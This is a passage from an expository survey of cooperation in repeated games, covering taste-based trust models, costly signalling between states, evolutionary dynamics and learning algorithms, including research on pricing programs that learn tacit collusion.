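*A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* (Kartal and Müller, 2018) adds a taste for cooperation to the infinitely repeated game. Each player privately knows how much they value mutual cooperation, and chooses between a conditionally cooperative strategy and Always Defect. Players whose taste for cooperation is above a cutoff choose the cooperative strategy. The cutoff determines the share of players who cooperate, and that share is how much a player should trust a stranger to cooperate.

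In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 32 points, mutual defection 25, defecting alone 50 and cooperating alone 12, with δ = 0.5. A player with taste γ values mutual cooperation at 32^γ instead of 32, and γ is spread evenly between 1 and 1.25. If a share p of the others are conditional cooperators, a player should join them when

p(2 × 32^γ − 62) ≥ 13.

An equilibrium is a value of p, the share of players expected to cooperate, at which exactly that share want to cooperate. There are three, at about 75 per cent, 20 per cent and 0. The middle one is a tipping point. If people expect slightly more than 20 per cent to cooperate, even more will do so, and cooperation climbs towards 75 per cent. If they expect slightly less, it falls to 0. Differences in taste make cooperation possible here, but they do not determine whether it happens. Kartal and Müller focus on the most cooperative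 equilibrium.

#### Who moves first

Moving in turn makes cooperating less risky, as in the experiment by Ghidoni and Suetens. In this model, people with weaker tastes will also cooperate when players move in turn, once they have seen a partner do so. With the tastes in the example, about 82 per cent would return a first mover's cooperation, which gives first movers more reason to trust.

Kartal and Müller tested this with 280 subjects in Vienna, using the payoffs and δ from the example. This is the only one of the six games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment in which selfish players cannot sustain cooperation.

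| Version | First-round cooperation | Both cooperate, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 17% | 5% |
| Moving in turn | 31% of first movers; 62% of second movers after cooperation | 20% |
| Simultaneous moves, with chat before every round | 79% | 66% |

Only 3 per cent of second movers cooperated after a first-round defection, so most who cooperated were responding to what their partner had done. Most first movers still defected, although cooperating would have been worthwhile even for selfish ones if they had known how second movers would respond. If the partner reciprocated 62 per cent of the time and otherwise defected for good, a first mover who always cooperated would expect about 54 points, compared with 50 from always defecting. A slightly lower expectation of reciprocation would remove this advantage.

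Cooperation under simultaneous moves was higher than the 10 per cent in the 2011 experiment. The model can explain this if people in Vienna had stronger tastes for cooperation, but nobody observes tastes directly, so it is easy to assume they did after the fact. The effects of moving in turn and of chat are better evidence for the model, because Kartal and Müller predicted their direction without knowing their subjects' tastes.

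### Reassurance between states

Governments also have to judge each other's motives, and a mistake can do serious harm. Andrew Kydd, in a 2000 article and the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Two states that only want security may still arm against each other if each thinks the other is probably aggressive. Kydd argues that they can escape this through costly signals, concessions that a trustworthy state is willing to make but an aggressive one is not.

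Suppose a convincing gesture today would make Ann cooperate from the next round on. To a trustworthy Bob, who will go on cooperating with her, this is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, or $27, today. To an impatient Bob, who would exploit her once, it is worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or $3.60. A gesture that costs $10 therefore shows that Bob is trustworthy, while one that costs $2 proves nothing, since both kinds of Bob would make it. When the players start small, Ann has to risk a loss to learn which kind of Bob she faces. Here Bob pays for the gesture instead, so reassurance can work even if Ann will take no risk at all.

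The gesture can be unrelated to the matter in dispute. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of a country that shows its willingness to keep a treaty by making concessions on another issue.

Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to give up more intermediate-range missiles than the United States did, and in December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million without asking for anything in return. On Kydd's account, such steps persuaded Western leaders because an expansionist government would not have taken them. The inference is weaker if the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army, since an expansionist government might then have made the same cuts.

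### Trust as a running score

In all of these models trust is a belief about something hidden, such as the partner's patience or taste for cooperation. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, treat it instead as a score that both players can see and that one of them builds up. The score T lies between 0 and 1. In each round the builder either makes a costly effort (s = 1) or does not (s = 0), and the score becomes

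λT + (1 − λ)s,

where λ measures how long the other player, the trustee, remembers the past. The trustee cooperates when T reaches a threshold θ.

If trust starts at 0 and the threshold is θ = 0.5, a builder who makes the effort every time reaches the threshold after one round when λ = 0.3, two when λ = 0.6 and seven when λ = 0.9. (In the simulations that Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman report, it took around three, five and ten rounds.) Suppose each effort costs 1 and brings in 2 once the trustee cooperates. At δ = 0.75, the builder's total is then 2 for λ = 0.3, 0.5 for λ = 0.6 and −2.9 for λ = 0.9. A builder facing a long memory (high λ) would therefore not start. Low trust can persist in this model too, although neither player is uncertain about the other.

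Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman also claim that the builder should stop making the effort once trust is high enough. This does not follow from their payoffs, under which a trusted builder profits from each effort and gets nothing for stopping. More importantly, the trustee in their model loses nothing by trusting someone who makes no effort, and so might as well trust from the start. The threshold θ therefore describes a habit rather than a requirement of the payoffs. In the belief models, the threshold comes from what a player stands to lose, which is why smaller stakes call for less trust.

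The two kinds of model also treat betrayal differently. In a belief model, if Ann believes Bob plays Grim and he defects, she learns that she was wrong, and her trust drops to 0. In a score model with λ = 0.9, one lapse lowers a score of 0.9 only to 0.81, and Bob can raise it again by cooperating. The score therefore better describes a customer who forgives a good shop one bad purchase, and it doesn't assume that people have fixed characters. Belief models allow forgiveness only if they assume that trustworthy partners sometimes make mistakes.

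In Duffy and Fehr's experiment, cooperation did not carry over from one game to the next, although it would have under a trust score with a fixed threshold. Boczoń and colleagues suggest that measures such as p* work best for predicting the effects of large changes, because differences in behaviour tend to last longer after small or gradual changes.

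## Evolution and learning

In most of the models so far, players choose a strategy based on what they expect a partner to do. In evolutionary models, each member of a large population instead follows a fixed strategy. Members meet in pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful animals have more offspring or because people copy those who do well. In their review of such models, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth describe them as a basis for choosing among several Nash equilibria.

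### Tit-for-tat among defectors

The most common model is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Suppose the only strategies are Tit-for-tat and Always Defect, and members meet at random. With the running payoffs and δ = 0.75, the totals are those of the stag hunt described earlier. A Tit-for-tat player gets 4 against Tit-for-tat and −1 against Always Defect, while a defector gets 2 against Tit-for-tat and 0 against Always Defect. If a share x of the population plays Tit-for-tat, its average is 5x − 1, against 2x for Always Defect, so Tit-for-tat spreads if x is above 1/3.

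Populations that start with a share of cooperators below 1/3 end up with only defectors. These starting points form the learning basin of Always Defect. Its size equals the belief threshold p* here because there are only two strategies and players meet at random, so a player's chance of meeting a cooperator takes the place of a belief. With more strategies or other ways of learning, the two can differ.

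A few Tit-for-tat players cannot spread among defectors if they meet partners at random. In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton proposed that they could spread if they formed a small cluster, such as a family, and so met each other more often than chance would suggest. Axelrod recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that he worked out the mathematics of small clusters before he invited Hamilton to join him.

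Let k be the share of their meetings that members of the cluster have with each other. They earn 4k − (1 − k) on average. The cluster is so small that the defectors around it meet almost only defectors, and earn about 0. The cluster therefore grows if k is above 1/5. In general, it grows if

k > (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 + (1 − δ)ℓ).

The table compares this with the share of the whole population that Tit-for-tat needs when meetings are random, again with g = ℓ = 1.

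| δ | Share of meetings within the cluster | Share of the population with random meetings (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 11% |

Clustering helps cooperators most when players put little weight on future payoffs. It protects cooperators from exploitation and keeps defectors from profiting at their expense. If members of the cluster keep meeting each other at the same rate, their advantage grows as they multiply. Defectors cannot invade a population of Tit-for-tat players by clustering, because a defector earns 0 against another defector and 2 against a Tit-for-tat player, while the residents earn 4.

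### Why no strategy stays in place

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a small group of mutants with any other strategy earns less than the residents. Tit-for-tat fails this test because nobody in a tit-for-tat population ever defects, so a mutant who always cooperates earns as much as the residents. Selection does not remove this neutral mutant, and its numbers drift by chance.

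Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein showed that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy, according to García and van Veelen's *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved this for pure strategies in 1987, for cases where the future matters enough. Some histories never arise among the residents, so a mutant that behaves differently only after those histories does as well as the residents do. A second mutant can then create such a history and reward the first for behaving differently.

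For example, the first mutant could play Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and the second could play suspicious Tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. The table shows each row player's total under the running payoffs.

| | Against Tit-for-tat | Against Tit-for-two-tats | Against suspicious Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 4 | 1.14 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4 | 4 | 2 |
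| Suspicious Tit-for-tat | 2.86 | 5 | 0 |

A few suspicious players are enough to give Tit-for-two-tats an advantage over Tit-for-tat, because Tit-for-two-tats forgives their opening defection and avoids a long exchange of retaliation. Once Tit-for-two-tats makes up more than about 53 per cent of the population, the suspicious players also earn more than 4 and start to multiply. Neither mutant could have displaced Tit-for-tat without the other.

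#### Cycles

García and van Veelen use the term indirect invasion for a neutral mutant that opens the door to another strategy. They describe one path out of cooperation and one out of defection, and with the running payoffs each has a definite tipping point:

- Unconditional cooperators drift into a population of Tit-for-tat players. A defector earns 8 from an unconditional cooperator and 2 from a Tit-for-tat player, so defectors can invade once more than a third of the population cooperates unconditionally.
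- Suspicious Tit-for-tat drifts into a population of defectors, where it also defects in every round. Suppose a mutant then appears that cooperates twice before it starts copying its partner. It loses 1.75 to a defector but earns 2 from a suspicious player, who responds to its first move. It can invade once suspicious players make up more than 47 per cent of the population.

Drift occurs only in finite populations, because chance averages out in an infinite one. In a population of 512, roughly one neutral mutant in 170 will have descendants who at some point make up a third of the population. Because new mutants keep arriving, this eventually happens.

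In 2016 García and van Veelen proved that such a path leads out of every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if δ is high enough. Their 2018 simulations started with 512 or 1,024 defectors, with g = ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. Strategies were finite automata of any size, and mutations could add, remove or change their parts. Average payoffs rose and fell as the population moved between cooperation and defection, even though p* is only 1/6 with these values.

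Early simulations were often too short to show this. Axelrod ran his for 50 to 150 generations with 20 players, and still saw cooperation collapse and recover. David Fogel reported that cooperation emerged among defectors, but his runs ended after at most 1,000 generations, too early to show whether it would last. Kristian Lindgren ran some of his simulations for 90,000 generations and found cycles.

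If every equilibrium eventually gives way, equilibria can be compared by how much time a population spends at each. In 2005, Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak did this for three strategies, Always Defect, Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. They slightly reduced Tit-for-tat's payoff to account for the effort of tracking the partner's moves, which leaves Always Defect as the only strict equilibrium. When mutations were rare, finite populations in their model cycled from defection to Tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back, but could still spend nearly all their time at Tit-for-tat.

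In 2004 Nowak, Fudenberg and two colleagues showed that in a large population under weak selection, a single mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral one if selection starts to favour its strategy at a population share below one third. When Tit-for-tat invades defectors, that share is the belief threshold p*. In the running example p* is exactly 1/3, so a lone Tit-for-tat player is about as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

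How new strategies arise also affects the level of cooperation, and García and van Veelen argue that it matters more than how sophisticated the players are. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, study the evolution of strategies that cooperate with some probability after each outcome. Whether the population ended up cooperating or defecting depended on the mutation rate, how quickly newcomers replaced older members, and how much players remembered.

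### Mistakes and the cost of complexity

Neutral mutants can drift because they behave differently from the residents only in situations that never arise. Theorists have removed many of these mutants by letting players make occasional mistakes or by giving simple strategies an advantage, and the two approaches lead to sharply different results.

Mistakes make every history possible, so mutants that looked neutral start to earn more or less than the residents. For example, if a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, the two moves differ, so the player defects again and goes on exploiting the partner until another mistake intervenes. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot drift into this population as they can among Tit-for-tat players. (Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if δ is at least g, so it isn't available in the running example.)

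Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) argued that evolution favors efficient outcomes when players sometimes make mistakes. They assumed that players do not discount, that mistakes are extremely rare and that strategies have limited complexity. Under these assumptions, any evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma must produce almost constant cooperation. Always Defect fails because a mutant can cooperate once as a signal and return to defecting if the partner does not respond. Without discounting, one bad round does not change the average payoff, so mutants do as well as the residents do against Always Defect, and better against each other. The cluster formula leads to the same conclusion, since the cluster needed to invade shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

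Once payoffs are discounted, sending the signal lowers the mutant's payoff. At δ = 0.75 the total loss is 1, so a lone mutant among defectors does worse than the residents.

In 1992, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found, as Fudenberg and Maskin had, that stable strategies earn the highest joint payoff when players do not discount, but they did not assume that players make mistakes. They modelled strategies as machines with a number of internal states, and broke ties in payoff in favour of the machine with fewer states. Always Defect needs one state, while Tit-for-tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Tit-for-tat players never defect against each other, so a one-state machine that always cooperates can displace them. A cooperative machine therefore has to use its defecting state to survive. One such machine, Tat-for-tit, opens with a defection and changes its move whenever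 its partner defects, so two of them defect once and cooperate from then on.

Oscar Volij's 2002 paper, *In Defense of DEFECT*, also uses simplicity to break ties and finds that Always Defect is the only evolutionarily stable machine. The result depends on applying the tie-break earlier than Binmore and Samuelson do. Suppose a mutant that signals and then cooperates with its own kind enters a population of defectors. Mutants and defectors earn the same average payoff against defectors. Binmore and Samuelson next compare their payoffs against the mutant, where the mutant earns more. Volij compares complexity first, which rules out the mutant because it has more states. Any other strategy that does as well against defectors is also more complicated than Always Defect, so none can displace it. Cooperative machines lack this protection because equally simple machines can earn just as much against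 them.

| Work | Mistakes | When simplicity counts | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990 | Very rare | Never, but strategies have limited complexity | Cooperation |
| Binmore and Samuelson, 1992 | None | After earnings against residents and mutants | Cooperation |
| Volij, 2002 | None | After earnings against residents only | Defection |
| García and van Veelen, 2016 | None | Never | None, so the population cycles |

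Neither order follows from the payoffs. Volij's order fits a population in which mutants are so rare that even a tiny cost of complexity outweighs what they gain from meeting one another. Binmore and Samuelson's order fits a population in which the cost is small even compared with the gains from those rare meetings.

### Partners who can leave

Everything so far assumes that partners stay together until the game ends. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies a large anonymous population in which anyone can leave at any time for a new partner who knows nothing of their past. The threat of permanent defection then deters no one. Among Grim players, someone who defects once against each partner and then leaves earns $29 in every round.

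As in Ghosh and Ray's model, described earlier, the punishment has to come at the start of each relationship instead. Everyone defects for the first few rounds with a new partner, called a hazing period, then cooperates, and leaves any partner who departs from this sequence. With the running payoffs, one round of hazing is too short, because following the sequence is worth $71, while defecting as soon as cooperation begins and then moving on to a new partner is worth $74.86. With two rounds, following the sequence is worth $64.25 and moving on $61.51. Two rounds of mutual defection also deterred cheating between fixed partners, but they occurred only after someone defected, whereas here everyone goes through them with every new partner.

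Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, asked whether a population would reach such a sequence. In their model, each member adopts a sequence of m moves, the last of which repeats forever. Partners restart their sequences whenever their moves differ, and more successful sequences spread by the replicator dynamics.

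Their main argument compares Always Defect with its nearest cooperative neighbour, which defects m − 1 times and then cooperates. Both earn the same against every other sequence, because any partner who cooperates sooner meets a defection from either. Which of the two gains on the other therefore depends only on how common each is. Always Defect gains only if it is more than φ times as common as its neighbour, where

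φ = (δ + δ² + … + δ^(m−1) − g)/ℓ.

If all starting mixtures are equally likely, Always Defect starts out that common in a share 1/(1 + φ) of them when φ is positive. This is an upper limit on its learning basin. With the running payoffs and δ = 0.75:

| Moves in a sequence (m) | Longest hazing period before cooperation | Largest possible learning basin of Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 rounds | 76% |
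| 4 | 3 rounds | 58% |
| 5 | 4 rounds | 49% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 33% |

These percentages equal the p* values given earlier for fixed partners who punish a defection for two, three or four rounds or forever. Both settings involve the same trade-off between losing ℓ to a defector and gaining from lasting cooperation with a player of the same type. For sequences of three moves, 76 per cent is the exact size of the basin.

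Russell and colleagues prove that the basin of Always Defect shrinks towards zero as sequences get longer and players become more patient. Longer sequences alone do not guarantee this, since at δ = 0.75 the upper limit on its size never falls below a third.

A population that avoids permanent defection can still settle on an inefficient sequence. With seven moves, very patient players, and the running example's payoffs, there are 17 stable sequences, 16 of which end in lasting cooperation. The most efficient one has the shortest possible hazing period and cooperates from then on. In simulations with different payoffs, run from 100,000 starting points, sequences with longer hazing periods had the largest basins of attraction. Each of the other stable sequences defects at some point where the most efficient one cooperates, so players who cooperate early do worse while the population is still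 mixed.

Accidents also weaken the result. If partners who agree still have to start again with probability ε in each round, perhaps because one moves away, the effect on φ is the same as lowering δ to δ(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1 and the running payoffs, the upper limit on the basin of Always Defect cannot fall below 11 per cent, however patient the players are and however long their sequences. If ε is 0.5 or more, no cooperative sequence is stable.

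### Pricing programs

A computer program can learn from its own payoffs without belonging to a population. In Q-learning, a program keeps estimates of the total payoff each move will bring in each situation it can recognise. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, which researchers call exploration. When two such programs play each other, each one's best strategy changes as the other learns. The program that played against people in an experiment described earlier avoided this difficulty because it had learned against a fixed copy of human play.

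Much of the interest in what pairs of learning programs do in repeated games dates from 2020, when Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they typically ended up earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had apparently learned to punish price cuts, as players do in the cooperative equilibria of a repeated game.

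The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in 2026 that the collusion takes implausibly long to emerge, according to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026). Two shops that changed prices once a day would need about 1,370 years to play 500,000 rounds. Programs that changed prices every minute would need just under a year, if demand and costs stayed the same. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but each program would learn against a stand-in for its rival, and what it learned might not work against the real one.

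### How fast a program changes its mind

Martucci and colleagues study which equilibrium learning programs reach in a prisoner's dilemma simple enough to solve. Each program remembers only whether both players cooperated in the last round, so it has four possible rules. Two of these are Always Defect and a short-memory version of Grim that cooperates only after mutual cooperation. The programs keep exploring at a fixed rate.

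The equilibria depend on δ and on the exploration rate. Suppose each program makes a random move 10 per cent of the time. With the payoffs from the running example, Always Defect is the only equilibrium when δ is below 0.57, and Grim is also an equilibrium at any higher δ. If the sucker's loss is only 0.25, both are equilibria when δ is between about 0.56 and 0.95, and Always Defect is again the only equilibrium above that.

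It may seem odd that too much patience rules out cooperation. When the sucker's loss is small, a very patient program facing Grim does better to keep cooperating after a defection, since the partner will sooner or later cooperate by accident and restore mutual cooperation. But the best reply to a program that always cooperates is to defect, so Grim is no longer an equilibrium. (The paper's list of contributions calls this a "unique-cooperation regime", but its formal result gives Always Defect as the only equilibrium there.)

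When both equilibria exist, the outcome depends partly on how the programs update. After a long run of play, each program estimates how good its moves are against the other's current rule, then shifts its old estimates part or all of the way towards the new ones. A program that shifts them all the way switches to its best reply at once, while one that shifts them gradually switches only when its estimate for one move overtakes its estimate for the other.

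Suppose one program plays Always Defect and the other plays Grim. Each would do better to adopt the other's rule, so whichever switches first determines the outcome. If programs switch immediately but sometimes skip an update at random, each is equally likely to switch first. If they update very gradually, the one with more to gain tends to switch first, because its estimates move faster. The table applies Martucci and colleagues' formula to the running payoffs, assuming that exploration is very rare. The gains are for a program deciding what to do after mutual cooperation.

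| δ | Defector's gain from switching | Grim player's gain from switching | Chance of ending in cooperation, immediate switching | Chance of ending in cooperation, very gradual updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 50% | 94% |

The two gains are the losses that Blonski and Spagnolo compared in their measure of riskiness, so from this starting point gradual updating favours cooperation when Grim is risk dominant and defection when it is not. Neither program computes anything like a belief threshold, but the sizes of the gains have a similar effect.

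If the programs start with random rules and switch at once, they end up playing Grim a quarter of the time. Martucci and colleagues prove that with gradual updating this share can be anything from 1/16 to 3/4. In one of their simulated settings, it rose by nearly 150 per cent as updating slowed.

These results assume that each program estimates its payoffs exactly before it updates. Real programs learn from limited samples, which can matter as much as the speed of updating. In 2023 Barfuss and Meylahn found that sampling errors roughly doubled how often learning programs ended in cooperation. There is also a third equilibrium, win-stay, lose-shift, when programs remember exactly who did what in the last round. Martucci and colleagues left it out to keep the problem manageable.

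### Exploring when dissatisfied

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) changes the rule for exploring. Players hold beliefs about each other's strategies and play close to their best reply. After each long stretch of play, a player may test these beliefs against what the others did. Players whose beliefs fail the test pick new ones at random. Players whose beliefs pass may still pick new ones, but are less likely to do so the higher their expected payoff. The probability is ξ^f, where ξ is a small number and f rises with that payoff.

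An equilibrium then lasts until a player is dissatisfied enough to abandon it. The table illustrates this with four of the equilibria described earlier for δ = 0.75. It assumes that ξ is 0.01 and f is a tenth of a player's average dollars per round.

| Equilibrium | Ann's average | Bob's average | Chance that the worse-off player explores after a passed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | $11.00 | $11.00 | 0.63% |
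| Turn-taking, Ann defects first | $17.43 | $13.57 | 0.19% |
| Ann defects once, then both cooperate | $22.25 | $15.50 | 0.08% |
| Lasting cooperation | $20.00 | $20.00 | 0.01% |

As ξ gets smaller, these differences widen. Wang and Wu prove that if everyone uses the same scoring function, then in the limit the players spend almost all their time at the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the most. Here that favours lasting cooperation.

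Changing one player's scoring function changes the result. Suppose Ann's score is only a twentieth of her average, so that the same income satisfies her half as much. Lasting cooperation then gives Ann a score of 1.0 and Bob 2.0. If Ann defects once before both cooperate, the scores are 1.11 and 1.55. The lower score is now 1.11 instead of 1.0, so the process favours the equilibrium that gives Ann the higher payoff. A player who is hard to satisfy does better because an arrangement lasts only if it suits that player.

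Wang and Wu also apply the theorem to firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough of the past and see each other's output accurately enough, with suitable settings every outcome that survives in the long run gives even the worst-off firm more profit than competition would. When the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to a monopoly's. Longer memory never lowers the payoff that the process selects for the worst-off firm, apart from small errors in the firms' beliefs.

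The theorem is about the long run, and the objection to Calvano and his co-authors' simulations may apply more strongly here. In the example, two players stuck in permanent defection would explore only about once in 80 tests, and the beliefs they then drew at random would seldom lead them to cooperate. Each test also needs enough rounds of play to make errors extremely rare. Lowering ξ makes the selection sharper, but it also takes longer.

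Other learning rules favour other outcomes in the same game. Wang and Wu mention one in which players experiment and accept changes according to payoffs, which leads to the equilibria with the highest total payoff, however it is divided. In another, players are either content or discontent with their current move, and they can settle on the highest total payoff even where that is not an equilibrium. If a game has one equilibrium that pays $24 and $16 and another that pays $19 each, a rule that maximises the total leads to the first, while Wang and Wu's rule with a common score leads to the second.
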